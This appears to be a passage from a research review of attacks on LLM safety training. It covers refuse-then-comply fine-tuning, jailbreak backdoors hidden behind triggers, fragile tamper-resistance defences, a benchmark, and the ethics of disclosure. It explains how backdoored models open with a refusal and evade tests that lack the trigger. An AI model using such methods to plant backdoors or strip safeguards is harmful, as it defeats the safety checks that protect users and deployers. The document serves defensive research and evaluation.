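Researchers should next attack the newer defences in ways their designers did not prepare for, especially with refuse-then-comply training and hidden triggers. The main attack papers also contain proposals, some with stronger evidence than others. Better tests matter as much as new ideas, because several defences looked strong until another team repeated the experiments.

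### Weaknesses beyond the first few tokens

Kazdan and colleagues call for more research on attacks that act beyond the first several tokens, and on defences against them. They want it to focus on harmless-looking data, because providers' filters now stop many openly harmful datasets. Guo and colleagues later weakened 16 models in much the same way with harmless data, which supports the case for this research.

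It is still unclear how much data such an attack needs. In Kazdan and colleagues' tests, the refuse-then-comply attack kept getting stronger as the dataset grew to 5,000 examples, while the older attacks seemed to level off at about 1,000. Guo and colleagues found that 100 to 200 examples had almost no effect on the two models they tested this way, and that the effect levelled off at about 1,000. If such attacks always need hundreds of similar examples, a provider could look for a pattern across the whole dataset, even when no single example looks harmful. Kazdan and colleagues knew of no method to identify the examples that damage safety. Methods such as DataShield have appeared since, and refuse-then-comply datasets would be a good test of them.

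Kazdan and colleagues also suggest combining the aligned-model defence with others. Their own results show that the choice of partner matters. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate (ASR) was 56% with no defence, 48% when the original model wrote the opening, and 47% with Llama Guard. If the two defences failed independently, using both would leave an ASR of

0.56 × (0.48 / 0.56) × (0.47 / 0.56) = 0.40

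A monitor trained on refuse-then-comply answers would probably be a better partner than a filter that an opening refusal may mislead.

### Harmful text at any position

Lyu and colleagues want models to recover from harmful text wherever it appears in an answer. Let S(i, q) be the probability that a model finishes safely after i tokens of refusal followed by q tokens of harmful text. An ordinary safety test measures S(0, 0), a prefilling test measures S(0, q), and the insertion test measures S(i, q) with i and q both above zero. A refuse-then-comply attack lowers S(i, 0), the probability that the model finishes safely after refusing, which neither the prefilling test nor the insertion test measures directly.

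Lyu and colleagues leave training on harmful text of different lengths to future work. They also suggest that automated attacks, which now mostly search for changes to the request, could search for weak points in the middle of an answer. Such a search is probably less urgent, because anyone who can write the middle of an answer can usually write its beginning too. A more informative experiment would be to give an insertion-trained model refuse-then-comply training and measure S(i, 0) before and after.

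*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a 2026 conference abstract, suggests that defences for open-weight models have not moved beyond shallow alignment, because prefilling and direct editing raise the attack success rate on these defences from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. Success with prefilling would support that claim. But editing removes an internal signal linked to refusal, so its success shows that the defences are fragile, but not that they act mainly on the first tokens. Kuo and colleagues' recommendation that researchers test such defences against other kinds of attack as well as harmful fine-tuning is easier to support.

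### Safety that doesn't depend on refusing

Guo and colleagues conclude that developers should stop relying so heavily on refusals. They plan to test whether preference training, such as DPO, has the same effect as the supervised training they used. They also want to study models that write code or use tools. Such a model could refuse in words and still carry out a harmful action, so a test would have to record what the model does as well as what it writes.

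Researchers who think harmless training breaks refusals because refusals follow fixed patterns of wording also expect it to break other formulaic behaviour, such as declining to answer an unanswerable question. This prediction is worth testing because it doesn't depend on whether a request is harmful. If harmless training can break "I don't know" in the same way as "I can't help with that", the problem probably lies in the fixed wording.

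Developers could first try varying the wording of refusals. Guo and colleagues worked with only 23 refusal prefixes, and Kazdan and colleagues suspect that formulaic refusals make their attack easier. To measure how much the wording matters, researchers could train one copy of a model with uniform refusals and another with varied ones, then attack both.

Replacing refusals may only change what an attacker has to undo. If a model gives a safer answer instead of refusing, an attacker might train it to follow that answer with the harmful one. Leaving dangerous facts out of the pretraining data avoids this problem, but only for the subjects a developer chooses to remove.

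### Models that misbehave only on a trigger

Reading the whole answer doesn't help if the test never causes the model to misbehave. In 2023, Cao and colleagues trained models to comply with harmful requests only when a hidden trigger was present. The table gives results on 300 harmful requests for one of their two more persistent versions. The last two columns show how often the trigger still worked after they retrained the models on safety examples.

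| Model | Refusals without trigger, original → backdoored | Harmful answers with trigger | After moderate retraining | After heavier retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100% → 100% | 96.3% | 92% | 25.3% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 99.7% → 99.3% | 99% | 91% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85.3% → 100% | 96% | 81.7% | 72% |

The backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo would have appeared safer than the original in a safety test without the trigger. The attack was less well hidden on a second set of 50 requests, where Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 98% before the attack and 82% after it. The heavier retraining also lowered the models' conversation scores by 9% to 25% compared with the originals.

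*Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported a more durable backdoor in November, with an average attack success rate of 93.9% across eight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 98.6% with the trigger and 1.4% without it, which is about three of the 208 test requests.

Even when the trigger is present, the backdoored model opens with a refusal. A test that reads only openings would therefore miss the harm even if the tester knew the trigger, and a test that reads full answers would miss it if the tester didn't. If a share π of the test requests contains the trigger, a full-answer test with a perfect judge reports

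ASR = π × ASR_trigger + (1 − π) × ASR_plain

For Llama-3.1-8B, including the trigger in one in every hundred requests would raise the result only from 1.4% to 2.4%. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would probably never include it.

Retraining removed this backdoor but also made the model less capable. The attack success rate was still 98.1% after three passes over the safety data and 85.6% after five. Seven passes reduced it to 4.3%, but the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, fell from 47.2% to 38.1%. Training on a better mixture of safety and general data might preserve more of the model's ability.

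The same paper shows that a backdoor's persistence in one experiment can be a poor guide to its persistence in another. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues rebuilt the 2023 backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, retraining reduced its attack success rate from 97.1% to 14.4%. In the original study, the backdoor had mostly survived moderate retraining.

The two attacks also threaten different people. Cao and colleagues put a backdoor into GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. The 2026 attack requires control over the training procedure, which such services don't normally give customers. Someone who removes a model's refusals for private use doesn't need a trigger, so the 2026 attack mainly threatens organisations that deploy models trained by someone else.

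Finding a backdoor without knowing its trigger is an important research problem. One detector that Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested caught none of the triggered requests at a false alarm rate of 5%. Monitoring a model's answers during ordinary use has an advantage over testing it before release, because the harmful text has to appear when someone uses the trigger.

### Repeating the same attack

A convincing test of a defence has to run each attack several times. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the original tests of RepNoise with the same defended model, code, data and training settings. Their only change was to shuffle the training examples, and they ran each attack five times.

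At two of the three learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. Without shuffling, the team reproduced the original result, so RepNoise's designers had reported their experiment correctly. They had measured one outcome of a random process, and an attacker can run the process again. If one run in five breaks a defence, the chance that at least one of five independent runs does so is

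1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

Qi, Wei and colleagues tested TAR as a way to block access to knowledge about biological weapons. They found that results could change a great deal with a different implementation of the training software, slightly different training settings or a small change in the format of the test questions. Researchers should therefore report the worst result for the defender as well as the average.

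Some researchers recommend narrower claims about what a defence can withstand. The security industry, for example, certifies some safes to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A defence could have a similar rating for a stated type of attack and amount of computation. The attacker in such a test should know how the defence works, since developers can't expect to keep the design of a public model's defence secret.

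### A standard benchmark

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, built a common set of tests for changes to a model's weights or internal states. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks, with 40 trials of different settings for each pairing. The result for each model is the highest harmfulness score that leaves it reasonably useful:

H* = max H(a, s), subject to U(a, s) ≥ 0.9 U₀

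Here a is the attack, s is its settings, H is the StrongREJECT score from 0 to 1, and U₀ and U are the MMLU-Pro scores before and after the attack. H* was above 0.74 for all 21 models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences.

Limiting how much usefulness the model can lose makes the results more realistic. When the search on Qwen3-8B maximised harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. That model would comply with harmful requests but might be of little help with them.

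Usefulness scores also measure how much a defence weakens a model's abilities. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but the defended model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also ran their own tests of seven defences on three models. No defence resisted all the attacks while keeping the model useful. One experiment used a weaker attack, in which the attacker could train for at most 64 steps and harmful examples made up 2% of the data. Tuning Booster's settings lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength version, the score was at least 0.82 with every defence in the comparison. Booster might therefore help a provider that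 filters its customers' data, even though it offers little protection once the weights are public.

The benchmark tests usefulness with 560 questions, so a score of 45% has a standard error of about 2 points. The permitted loss is only 4.5 points, so some of the selected attacks may have reduced usefulness by more than that. Choosing the highest of 40 harmfulness scores also favours runs that the scoring model happened to rate too high.

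The nine attacks don't include refuse-then-comply training. Adding it would require checking the scoring, since a StrongREJECT judge may count answers that refuse and then comply as refusals. Developers could optimise their defences for the benchmark, so it would need new attacks from time to time.

### Budgets and independent testers

The number of training steps a defence withstands is hard to interpret without knowing what those steps cost. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200, or two cents a step. If the cost per step is proportional to model size, the same attack on a 40-billion-parameter model would cost about $1,200. The number of steps needed might also change with size, but the post's author knew of no rigorous study of this.

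A stated budget should include failed attempts. Forty attacks at $200 each would cost $8,000, far more than the successful run alone but still affordable for many organisations. Step counts are comparable only when each step processes a similar amount of text, so researchers should report training tokens and computing time.

Independent testing matters because a defence's designers tend to test the attacks they had in mind. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while tests by other teams had confirmed resistance to only several hundred. Developers of open-weight models may not test thoroughly enough. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports that their public disclosures did not suggest they had comprehensively evaluated what their models could do after someone removed the safeguards.

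### Should researchers publish attacks?

Kazdan and colleagues first told OpenAI about the refuse-then-comply attack on 17 January 2025 and submitted a formal security report six days later. OpenAI acknowledged the vulnerability and awarded them a bounty on 21 February. The researchers also informed Anthropic. Both companies confirmed that they understood the problem and gave permission to publish. The researchers said they published to warn other providers.

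That reason is sound, because other companies sell fine-tuning and had no part in the private reports. Defenders can also use the result without knowing every detail of the attack. For example, a demonstration of a model that refuses and then complies shows them that a safety test needs to check more than the opening of a response.

Attackers can also learn from this research. The experiment on GPT-4o cost about $85, so the price would have stopped few people from repeating it. Like that attack, the persistent backdoor of November 2026 puts a refusal before the harmful text. Its designers cite the earlier attack, but they present their design as a response to the weaknesses of older backdoors.

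The balance between the benefits and risks of publishing an attack depends on whether someone can fix the problem. A provider can respond to a private report by changing its data checks or monitoring its models' answers. Someone with open weights can already remove refusals by simpler means, so they gain little from an attack designed to pass a provider's data filter. Notifying providers and then publishing, as Kazdan and colleagues did, therefore seems justified.

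OpenAI began closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform more than a year after it paid the bounty, but the closure doesn't show whether the remaining service would stop the attack. Repeating the experiment on the current services, with the providers' permission, would answer that question.

Other teams have handled publication differently. Guo and colleagues released their code. In their impact statement, they acknowledge that people could misuse the method but don't mention notifying Google or OpenAI, whose models they had attacked. Zhang, Sun and colleagues say they published their backdoor to help others evaluate defences, and they ask future researchers to consider the risks of releasing models, code and data. It is harder to privately notify those a backdoor could affect, because they include any organisation that uses a model from an outside source.

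Withholding everything would make defences harder to test. RepNoise's designers had released the defended model and the code, which allowed Qi, Wei and colleagues to show that the defence was unreliable. Researchers should therefore publish defences in full wherever possible, so that others can try to break them. For attacks, they could publish the success rates and a description of the model's behaviour, and share the training data and code only with people who test defences. This would make some results harder to check, but a description is often enough to start building a defence. HaloGuard's developers, for example, generated their own answers that refuse and then comply, and used them to train their monitor.
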